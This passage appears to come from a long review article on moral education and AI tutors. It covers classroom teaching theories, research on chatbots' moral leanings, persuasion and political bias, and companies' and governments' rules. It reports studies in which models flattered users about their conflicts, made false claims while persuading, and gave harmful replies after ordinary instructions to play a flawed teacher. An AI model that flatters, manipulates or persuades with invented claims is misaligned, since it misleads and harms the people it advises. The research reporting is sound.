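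Other critics make a similar complaint about living people. In a 2019 article that Prendergast quotes, Tillson pointed out that a stable and peaceful society may still keep slaves or despise outsiders. In *Moral education within the social contract*, D'Olimpio (2019) asks "whose contract is it anyway?", thinking of the groups that such contracts have historically excluded. Critics of the neutral chair worried most about a black pupil whose classmates debate whether she is their equal. "Treat others fairly" protects her if "others" means everybody, but the problem of sociality doesn't show that it does. Hand needs a further argument to settle the question of racial equality, and there are good ones, such as the argument that races don't differ in any way that could justify unequal treatment.

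Clayton and Stevens also ask why a contractarian should object to indoctrination. If the point of moral standards is peace, and a little propaganda would secure peace better than argument, it seems contractarians should favor propaganda. Hand says that people often abandon indoctrinated beliefs once the authority behind them is gone, but Clayton and Stevens cite research finding that children from strict religious denominations tend to keep their religious preferences. Hand's other, stronger reason is that people who hold a belief without reasons are slow to correct it when it is wrong, and any list of standards may contain mistakes. That isn't a contractarian reason, but a teacher can accept it without being a contractarian.

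Zrudlo goes further in *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* (2021), arguing that Hand's justification fails by its own standards and could lead a teacher to indoctrinate by accident. This could happen if she presses the argument on pupils who have noticed a real gap in it, as the pupil with the sweets did.

### Arguing for a view and inviting dissent

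The approaches discussed so far either steer students towards an answer or avoid steering them. In 2014 Warnick and Smith proposed a third, "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher argues for a view but invites students to disagree. They think learning to be rational has several parts, so the evidence alone can't determine how a teacher should proceed. For example, students may need to hear someone make a good case and reach a conclusion, which Mary Warnock thought a neutral teacher never lets them see, but they also need practice in resisting a good case.

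On the homework question, a soft-directive tutor might say that sharing the answers would be unfair to the rest of the class, and then ask what the friend would say to that. On abortion, a teacher could give her own view and ask for the strongest objection to it, but Hand's scheme has no place for this if she is trying to persuade. Tes' *Research corner* describes Maughn Gregory's "procedurally directive" approach as a more nuanced alternative to Hand's two categories. It is closer to Stenhouse's approach, at least in name, because it puts the direction into the procedure. Tillson's *When to Teach for Belief* (2017) takes these criticisms seriously enough to reject two of Hand's main arguments for the epistemic test, but keeps the test for "momentous" propositions. Hand's *Revisited* (2026) surveys eighteen years of objections and defends the test again.

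Soft-directive teaching depends on students believing that the teacher's invitation to disagree is sincere. The pupils Elliott interviewed kept quiet just because of what they assumed their teacher thought, and students have far more reason to do so when the teacher has just argued for a conclusion. The teacher can at least check whether the invitation is working by tracking how often students disagree and what happens to the discussion when they do.

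## How chatbots answer moral questions and change minds

A teacher usually knows when she is arguing for a view, but a company may not know which way its AI tutor leans until someone tests it, because training shapes the model's answers without anyone writing them out. Researchers have compared models' answers to moral questions with people's, and have measured whether people change their minds after talking to a model. Most of the models in these tests date from 2022 to 2025, and newer versions have since replaced them, so the methods and broad patterns are more useful than any one model's score.

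### Which wrongs models take most seriously

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short scenes that other researchers had put to a national sample of Americans ten years earlier. In each scene someone does something arguably wrong, such as copying a classmate's answers on a make-up final exam, and the respondent rates it from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The scenes come from moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues sort moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives tend to weigh the foundations more equally.

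The models, which included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans had, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average than the smaller ones.

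This lean is probably harmless for the homework question. A model that takes unfairness more seriously than most Americans do, and disloyalty less seriously, is unlikely to excuse copying as friendship. The lean could matter more to the student who must weigh loyalty to her team against care for her sick grandmother, because it would push a tutor towards telling her to quit the team. That is a guess, because Kirgis had the models rate wrongs one at a time rather than choose between them.

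The comparison also doesn't show that the models are wrong, since the average American's view of loyalty isn't a standard of correctness. Kirgis suggests that loyalty in these scenes may often conflict with honesty, which companies train their models to value. Still, a school whose families care deeply about loyalty and authority would want to know about this difference before buying the tutor.

A new version of a model can answer moral questions differently from the old one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put two dilemmas to two OpenAI models, 1,000 times each. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 41.5% of its replies, while o1-mini, released a few months later, did so in 99.2%. In the second, the only way to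 stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge. GPT-4o never recommended pushing him, but o1-mini did in 40.1% of its replies. The study required yes-or-no answers and used only one wording of each dilemma, so the change might be smaller in ordinary conversation. But a school that tests its tutor in the spring could have a tutor that answers differently by the autumn, without anyone at the school changing anything.

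### Models that play a teacher

Schools usually want a model to behave like a teacher. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, told 14 models to act as teachers and gave them 88 dilemmas from school life, such as whether to keep a confidence or follow the school's rules. Nine experts sorted each answer into one of Kohlberg's three levels of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at level 1, from rules and other people's expectations at level 2, and from principles at level 3. The table shows the average level for five of the models.

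| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.75 | 2.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.99 | 2.88 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to the cultural norms in the training data. That may be part of the explanation, but the differences are suspiciously large. DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 2.00 in all five categories of dilemma in English, yet the experts put nearly all its Chinese answers at level 3. Perhaps the form of the English answers led the experts to give them all the same level. Another model, Qwen3-235B without its reasoning mode, has identical English and Chinese scores in every category, which looks like a copying error. So the table is weak evidence that any tutor reasons better in one language than in another, though it is a good reason to test a tutor in every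 language its students use.

The models also answered personality questionnaires and scored as more honest and humble, and less emotional, than 100 working teachers. A model can learn from its training text how a good teacher is supposed to describe herself, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would treat a student.

The results were more worrying in another test, in which the team told the models to play a teacher with a flaw, such as laziness or rudeness, and then gave them a message from a student. The experts judged 13% of Baichuan2-7B's replies harmful, 64% of Claude 3.7's and 92% of DeepSeek-R1's. Switching on Qwen3-235B's reasoning mode raised its rate from 68% to 89%, possibly because a more capable model is better at following a bad instruction. The instructions were ordinary text that any user can type, so a careless school or a bored student may be able to override the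 values a company trains into a model.

### Do models stay neutral?

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, to choose between descriptions of how an AI might teach. A panel of 23 experts in education and related fields had rated 48 principles. Autenrieth turned each principle into three scenarios: one that followed it, one that was neutral, and one that went against it. GPT-5.1 then compared every pair of the 144 scenarios ten times, making 102,960 choices.

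GPT-5.1's choices were very consistent. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and it broke this rule in only 22 of 10,000 sampled cases. Random choices would have broken it about a quarter of the time. A scenario in which the AI lets students find a pattern by asking "What do you notice?" ranked fifth, and one that portrayed Western culture as superior came last.

The experts disagreed about whether an AI should pass on values. In the final round, nine of the 17 experts thought teaching values actively and staying neutral were both important, five preferred active teaching and three preferred neutrality. GPT-5.1 firmly rejected "false balance" and favoured telling students which statements are facts and which are opinions. The experts were also wary of AI giving emotional support. Only one wanted an AI to provide it directly, and eight preferred the AI to notice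 a student's stress and refer them to a person. GPT-5.1, however, gave the emotional side of teaching its highest priority. Autenrieth concludes that the model takes sides where the experts are divided.

This conclusion goes further than the method allows. GPT-5.1 could answer only "A" or "B", so it could express neutrality only by splitting its ten answers evenly, as it did for about a tenth of the pairs. Rejecting false balance is also compatible with procedural neutrality. A teacher can refuse to stage a debate about whether the Holocaust happened and still keep her opinion on abortion to herself. GPT-5.1 was also choosing between descriptions of teaching, in German, which doesn't show what it would say to a student who asked about abortion.

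The companies have tested neutrality on political questions more directly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by declaring that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, the company wrote 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that ranged from liberal to conservative. It then looked for five faults:

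- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- reinforcing the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- favouring one side of an ambiguous topic
- refusing to answer without good reason

GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models in a test that also found "moderate bias in response to challenging, emotionally charged prompts" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). A frightened student asking whether abortion is wrong is more likely than a calm student to write such a prompt.

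OpenAI found signs of political bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses, but most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to politics. The rate among political questions must be higher, and we can't work out how much higher from the overall figure.

Anthropic used a different method, giving models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics and comparing how well they answered the two sides. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports even-handedness scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 96% for Grok 4 and 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader was a Claude model, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't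 do what the user had asked. The company admitted that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

Such a test checks roughly what Stenhouse wanted from a neutral chair, that each side gets an equally good hearing. Like his rule, it can't show whether a question should be treated as having two sides. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against racial equality would get full marks for that pair.

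### Advice with and without reasons

Even a model that treats both sides fairly will sometimes tell a user what to do. The first well-known study of how such advice affects users dates from December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed American adults one of these answers with either the lever or the footbridge dilemma, and asked them to judge the dilemma themselves. Some knew the answer came from ChatGPT, while others thought a moral advisor had written it.

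Readers moved towards the advice in both dilemmas, and in the footbridge case it reversed the majority's view. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but many of them must have been wrong. Krügel and colleagues had assigned the advice at random, so without it the groups should have judged alike on average. But the judgements people said they would have made without the advice still differed according to which advice they had read.

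As planned, the analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 people who could correctly say what the advice was and who gave it. They were presumably the most attentive readers, so the effect may be smaller on someone who skims the answer.

A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that the advice influences people even when it comes without an argument. This is a problem for those who, like Hand, defend directive teaching on the ground that the teacher gives good reasons. If students accept an answer just as readily without reasons, we can't assume that the reasons a tutor gives are why they believe it. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that a moral lesson has worked. Lickona used a better test with his six-year-olds, checking whether they could apply the idea to new stories.

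Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions much as an expert's did. It didn't affect every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly hard to change. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both kinds of advice more. Students who take a dilemma to a chatbot because they are anxious about choosing badly may therefore be among the easiest to influence.

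### A lean that nobody asked for

The people in Krügel's experiment knew they were reading advice. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the effect of a political slant in ordinary information. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and had each person chat with one of three versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. Hidden instructions gave one version a liberal slant and another a conservative slant, and the third was neutral.

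In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most used the chatbot as a student might use a tutor, with about 81% beginning by asking it to explain the topic and only about 6% asking for its opinion. Even so, in five of eight comparisons with the neutral version of the chatbot, participants' opinions moved significantly towards the chatbot's slant.

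In the other task, they played a mayor dividing a budget, first on their own and then after talking to the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more.

Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the slanted versions' conversations and the neutral one's. The subject matter did differ, with the conservative version bringing up the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one bringing up fairness and vulnerable residents. Critics of the neutral chair had made much the same point about his evidence packs.

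About 54% of the people with a slanted version noticed the slant, and their views seem to have moved as far as everyone else's. Fisher and colleagues treat this result as tentative because the groups were small and researchers can't randomly assign people to notice a slant. If it holds, it weakens the case for having teachers or tutors announce their position to put students on guard.

The neutral version also shifted people's opinions. On a standard political quiz, it declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions. On the two topics that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. The facts may have favoured that side, or its summaries may have been slanted, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. So a tutor that doesn't state its opinions can still change a student's mind, and a company that wants a neutral tutor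 has to check what students believe after the conversation as well as what the tutor said.

These slants were deliberate and strong, the topics were obscure, and the researchers measured opinions right after the chat. A commercial tutor's accidental lean is probably weaker, and most adults have firmer views on abortion than on covenant marriage.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

The largest of these experiments tested models that were trying to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a model. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Those who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the view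 it argued for than people who had no such conversation. The difference was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3.

About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. Conversation was also more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, and the most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. One of the least effective strategies was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging. Of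 the eight, it is the closest to values clarification, so a tutor that mostly asks and listens may push students less than one that explains. But the models may have been bad at deep canvassing.

The chatbots became less accurate as they made more claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It seems that a model told to produce a lot of evidence runs out of accurate claims and makes more false ones. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since a Llama model became no more convincing when the researchers told it to make facts up.

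This makes "give reasons" an incomplete rule for directive teaching. A tutor that answers the abortion question with 25 claims in nine minutes appears to be giving reasons, but very few fifteen-year-olds could check them, and a third might be false. The student's belief then depends on the number of reasons and her trust in the tutor, so she is not much better off than if it had indoctrinated her. The homework question needs only two or three reasons, which she can judge for herself.

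Hackenburg's models were told to persuade, which a school tutor normally isn't, and adults outside an experiment rarely spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. But the experiment gives some idea of how persuasive a tutor could be if a government or a company wanted it to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who included four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than even the experts. The comparison covered only typed conversation, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a teacher the student has known for years.

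### Flattery in personal conflicts

A tutor that follows the clarification approach doesn't argue for anything, which avoids most of these problems. Its particular danger is sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or was thinking of doing. They used three sets of material:

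- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%.
- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, someone described a quarrel and the other users decided that this person was in the wrong. The models took the person's side in 51% of cases.
- In 6,560 statements, a user described doing something harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. The models endorsed 47%.

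Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as models affirming users 49% more often than humans do. The figure seems to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), so on ordinary advice the models approved more than twice as often as people. The Reddit result is weaker than it looks, because the set contains no cases in which the writer was right, and a model answering at random would have scored 50%. The percentages also leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly one in ten.

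The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people whose model endorsed their behaviour were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsing ones.

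People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Neither a warm tone nor knowing that an AI had written the reply changed how they judged the conflict. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so they have a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

None of the experiments included a neutral model, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took a neutral reply as approval. This is a serious problem for values clarification, in which the teacher accepts the student's answer. The student with the sick grandmother might take that acceptance as agreement, whatever she had decided. Someone who writes "I'm just being a good friend, right?" about sharing homework is even more likely to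 read approval into any answer that isn't a no.

The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. The seven criteria of values clarification don't include considering other people either. A tutor that worked through all seven with the student but never brought up her mother or her teammates could have the same narrowing effect, even without praising her.

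### Would students react like these adults?

Krügel, Fisher, Hackenburg, Cheng and their colleagues all recruited adults, so their results may not carry over to a fourteen-year-old. The effects on students could be larger. Hackenburg's participants had often made up their minds already, whereas many students have never thought about a question before asking a tutor. Fisher's results held among people who knew nothing about the topic, which suggests that a model can shape a new opinion as well as change an existing one. In one of Cheng's experiments, flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and students may well see a tutor that way if their school has told them to use it. A student may also talk to the same tutor for years, and a nine-minute conversation is a poor guide to the effects of that.

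On the other hand, teenagers hear comments on their choices every day from parents, friends and teachers, and many enjoy disagreeing with anything that sounds like an adult. Younger children may not follow the arguments, as Kohlberg found with his own son. Fisher and colleagues also found signs that people who knew more about AI were harder to influence, and some students know more about AI than their teachers do.

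These experiments measured opinions, intentions and letters, but not conduct, which may not match what people say, as Hartshorne and May found. They also didn't measure whether anyone became better at moral reasoning, which was the aim of Kohlberg's dilemma discussions. A chatbot could move a student towards the right answer without improving her reasoning. It could also teach her to defend her existing opinion better.

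To find out, researchers would have to test chatbots the way Blatt tested classroom discussion. They would randomly assign some students to argue about dilemmas with a chatbot, and others to discuss the same dilemmas with classmates or spend the time using the chatbot for something else. Some months later, they would score the students' reasoning on new dilemmas. The comparison with classmates is the important one because Kohlberg's method depended on them. A chatbot can write a more advanced argument than the student's, but it has no stake in the answer and may start agreeing with the student at the first objection.

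## What companies, governments and campaigners ask of AI tutors

Companies and governments have written rules for chatbots without waiting for experiments on students. AI companies have published the most detailed rules on moral questions, while governments have concentrated on safety, privacy and political balance. As a result, a company's defaults largely determine what a student hears about abortion or copying homework, unless the school changes them.

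### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the two versions philosophically and practically similar. The sample questions and approved answers in the 2025 version together cover all three of the old classroom policies.

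| Sample question | What OpenAI wants | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, with no stance | Neutrality |
| "Is genocide justified?" | A clear statement that it is wrong | Teaching |
| "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" | "Yes, of course they should!" | Teaching |
| "Should I break up with him?" | "Only you can decide what's right for you", then a question about when the user's feelings changed | Clarification |

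Under OpenAI's guidance, the abortion question falls in the same category as euthanasia. The model should give the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance corresponds to the behavioural test for an open question, and evidential support to the epistemic test. The exception for violations of fundamental human rights resembles the political test. OpenAI does not explain what the model should do when the tests give different results, as they do about gay sex.

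The student with the sick grandmother would get something close to values clarification. OpenAI's approved reply about the break-up resembles the method of Raths, who wanted teachers to ask a question or two and leave the decision to the student. Like his seven criteria, the reply leaves out other people. It asks only about the user's feelings and never mentions the boyfriend's.

Whether it is wrong to copy homework is a moral question, so by default the model should not take a stance. But OpenAI also tells the model to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, and copying homework is probably such a case. The model may then tell the student that copying is wrong, but it should not "offer blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user". This falls short of directive teaching, so a school that wants its tutor to teach honesty would have to add its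 own instructions.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have overdetermined answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of some of the old ones. The examples about genocide and tall people have obvious answers, but a student's loyalty to a friend who is failing is a less clear-cut case that the examples don't directly address.

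OpenAI defends its default by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In a March 2026 explanation, it added that training models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI already does some adjudicating when it has its models stay neutral on euthanasia but not on slavery. It is right to do so, since otherwise they would have to be neutral about slavery too. But the company can't avoid shaping opinion by declining to take sides. Fisher and colleagues found that their neutral chatbot also moved people's views. OpenAI partly recognises this, since it counts selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as ways of steering a user, and regards refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda".

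### Who can change the defaults

OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command. Its own fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then the product developer's instructions, then the user's requests. Guidelines come last, and even the context of a conversation can override them. The rule about objectivity is a user-level default, so a developer or a student can switch it off by asking.

In one example in the Spec, a developer has told the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The approved answer begins with "No", and OpenAI marks "I don't have any opinions on that" as a violation. OpenAI admits the user may not know that the developer changed the default. A company could therefore build a tutor on OpenAI's model that argues for one side on abortion, and a student might mistake its answers for the model's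 default ones. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception but leave developers "broad latitude".

The company is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. It encourages but doesn't require organisations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, so a school with one has more freedom than a student might expect.

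Students can change the default too. OpenAI wants the model to comply when someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", so a student who asks for the case against abortion should get it. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, the October 2026 version of OpenAI's guidelines lets users and developers explicitly ask for a viewpoint but bars the model from adopting one because it assumes the user would like it. A tutor that followed this rule would not tell a devout student that abortion is wrong and a secular one that it is fine.

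The rule will be difficult to keep, because the new version also requires the model to pay more attention to what it knows about people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand someone's intentions and preferences. The model may use what it remembers of a student's faith to choose an example, but her faith must not change its conclusion or bias its summary of the arguments, a separation that human teachers also find hard.

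OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, so the company reorganised its rules around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and take care over their work and the people it affects. Supporting agency means helping people understand their options and make their own choices, which is very close to what the founders of values clarification wanted. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI goes a little further than they did. It wants the model to consider how a user might respond to consequences they have overlooked, for example before they send an angry email, and to help them reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision. A tutor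 could therefore mention to the student with the grandmother that her mother looks exhausted, but could not decide for her that family comes first.

### Rules for users under 18

None of this was written mainly for schoolchildren. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced extra principles for users aged 13 to 17, which commit the company to putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging offline relationships, being clear about expectations, and treating teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults. The model should take extra care over self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI was also introducing software to estimate users' ages, and said it would apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure.

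The announcement includes no separate rule for contested moral questions, and the rest of the Spec applies to teenagers as it does to adults, so a 13-year-old who asks about abortion should get much the same neutrality as a 40-year-old. Stenhouse asked for neutrality only at a certain stage of education, but OpenAI has extended a similar rule to everyone. Wynne would have objected that a young student asking about homework needs more moral guidance than an adult, and OpenAI's defaults don't provide it.

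OpenAI presents its commitment to offline relationships as a safety measure, but it may also help with moral questions. A model that follows it would suggest that the student talk to her mother and her coach before leaving the team. That would involve other people, whom both values clarification and flattering chatbots tend to leave out.

### Anthropic, Google, Khan Academy and Microsoft

Anthropic wants similar behaviour from its Claude models but takes a different approach. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the gap has widened. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest, caring and wise, and to treat people across moral and political divides as fairly as a judge or civil servant would. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and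 not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. If asked, it can say that it has a view but decline to share it. Anthropic also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear, and wants Claude to help people think more independently rather than rely on Claude.

This approach combines neutrality on contested questions with a kind of character education for the model. In a classroom, it would most resemble a teacher of good character who keeps her politics to herself. It might handle questions like the homework one better than a list of rules would, because an honest adviser doesn't need a separate instruction about copying. But a school can more easily check whether a tutor follows a rule than whether it has good character.

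Google and Khan Academy mostly describe how their tutors help with schoolwork. Google's Guided Learning mode, added to Gemini in 2025, takes students through a problem with questions and explanations. Khan Academy designed its tutor, Khanmigo, to lead students towards an answer without giving it to them, and lets teachers and parents read the conversations. A tutor can use these methods under more than one policy, since its questions can steer a student or help her clarify her own values. Letting adults read the chats matters more morally, because it ends the privacy that lets students ask embarrassing questions but also lets bad lessons go unnoticed.

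Microsoft has made promises that schools can enforce. *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (Keierleber, 2 December 2026) reports that the company had published a plain-language guide for parents to its school tools and their controls. In September it had accepted ten principles written by the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest US teachers' union. School districts can add these to their contracts, and about two dozen had shown interest. The principles forbid Microsoft to train models on students' or teachers' data and require it to report a data breach within 72 hours. If the company breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages. Anthropic has also adopted the principles.

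The terms Keierleber describes concern privacy and safety, and don't require tutors to teach values, stay neutral or help students clarify their own. A tutor could meet all of them and still tell students that copying homework is fine. The closest they come to a moral question is a ban on companion-style chatbots "designed to foster emotional attachment". This ban may still do some good, since students who are attached to a chatbot are probably less likely to doubt its advice.

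### England: political balance and a minister's doubts

In England, the Education Act 1996 already forbids state schools to promote partisan political views in their teaching. When political issues come to pupils' attention at school, schools must take reasonable steps to present opposing views in a balanced way. Like Germany's Beutelsbach Consensus, the Act allows teachers to mention their own opinions. Under government guidance from 2022, schools need not present opposing views on shared principles such as the rejection of racism, which answers the worst objection to Stenhouse's neutral chair.

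The duty falls on the school, not the company that sells the tutor, so a head teacher who tells a class to use a chatbot for a project on immigration should want to know how balanced its answers are. The law is less clear about a pupil who brings up the subject herself while doing maths homework. The duty covers only political issues. Whether abortion should be legal is certainly a political issue, but whether it is wrong for a particular woman to have an abortion is less obviously political, and whether to copy homework is not political at all.

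The Department for Education also publishes safety standards for generative AI products in schools. A revision in January 2026 added sections on pupils' thinking, their emotional and social development, their mental health, and manipulation. The section on manipulation is the most relevant to values. It tells developers to avoid techniques such as flattery, which limits how a tutor may influence a pupil, but it doesn't specify what the tutor should say.

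The Department for Education has concentrated on safety in other statements too. Its *Schools* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, refers head teachers to a policy paper on the opportunities, risks and legal responsibilities of generative AI. In April 2026 an MP asked whether schools and parents had to consent before primary pupils received the AI features in products such as Google's. The department's reply, *Primary Education* (2026), began by calling safety the top priority. Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026) reports that the chair of the Commons Education Committee thought schools "urgently need" a framework for AI. Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports that the government was working on a code of practice for education technology.

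Paul Waugh, the education minister who announced that work, went further two weeks later. Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reports his answer to a Conservative question about a "Wild West of AI chatbots" and their potential harm. Taken literally, the headline would rule out every AI tutor, a sharp change for a government that announced in January 2026 that it would develop AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Waugh's answer does not change the law, and he may have meant general assistants rather than tools made for schools, in which case tutors could continue.

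### Singapore and China

Singapore's Ministry of Education runs a national online learning platform with an AI tutor called the Learning Assistant. According to a reader's letter in The Straits Times' *Forum* (2026), the ministry says that teachers have to switch the assistant on, can limit how many exchanges a pupil has with it, and can withhold AI altogether. The ministry also says that the assistant prompts pupils to think instead of simply answering. The letter's writer called these safeguards sensible but pointed out that they "describe intentions rather than outcomes". The education minister had said in February that the ministry had no Singaporean data on whether AI erodes pupils' thinking.

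Control over the tutor's values is divided. The model's maker trains in its moral leanings, the ministry decides how the platform uses the model, and the teacher decides when pupils may use it. The safeguards in the letter let teachers control when and how much pupils use the assistant, but not what it says about abortion. Singapore's schools teach an official list of values, which includes integrity and care, so pupils there would still be taught specific values even if the tutor only asked questions.

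China comes closest to requiring the teaching of approved values. Its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. The official list has twelve values, including patriotism, justice, integrity and friendliness. As with the Children's Morality Code, the values can conflict. For example, a student deciding whether to share her homework may have to choose between integrity and friendliness.

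The prohibitions are more serious than the list. OpenAI's examples include a question about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square, and the company treats both a refusal and a bland description of the square as violations. The Chinese measures give providers good reason to prefer one of those two answers. A teacher can teach honesty and still let students hear every argument against it, but a tutor that has to leave out evidence against a government is withholding reasons from students. On most accounts that define indoctrination by its method, that is indoctrination.

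### Could *Mahmoud v. Taylor* reach a chatbot?

American law gives parents some power over what schools teach about values. In Montgomery County, Maryland, elementary school English lessons used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The school board at first told parents about the lessons and let them withdraw their children, then stopped. Muslim and Christian parents sued, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. The ruling required the board to notify parents before using the books and let them withdraw their children while the case continued.

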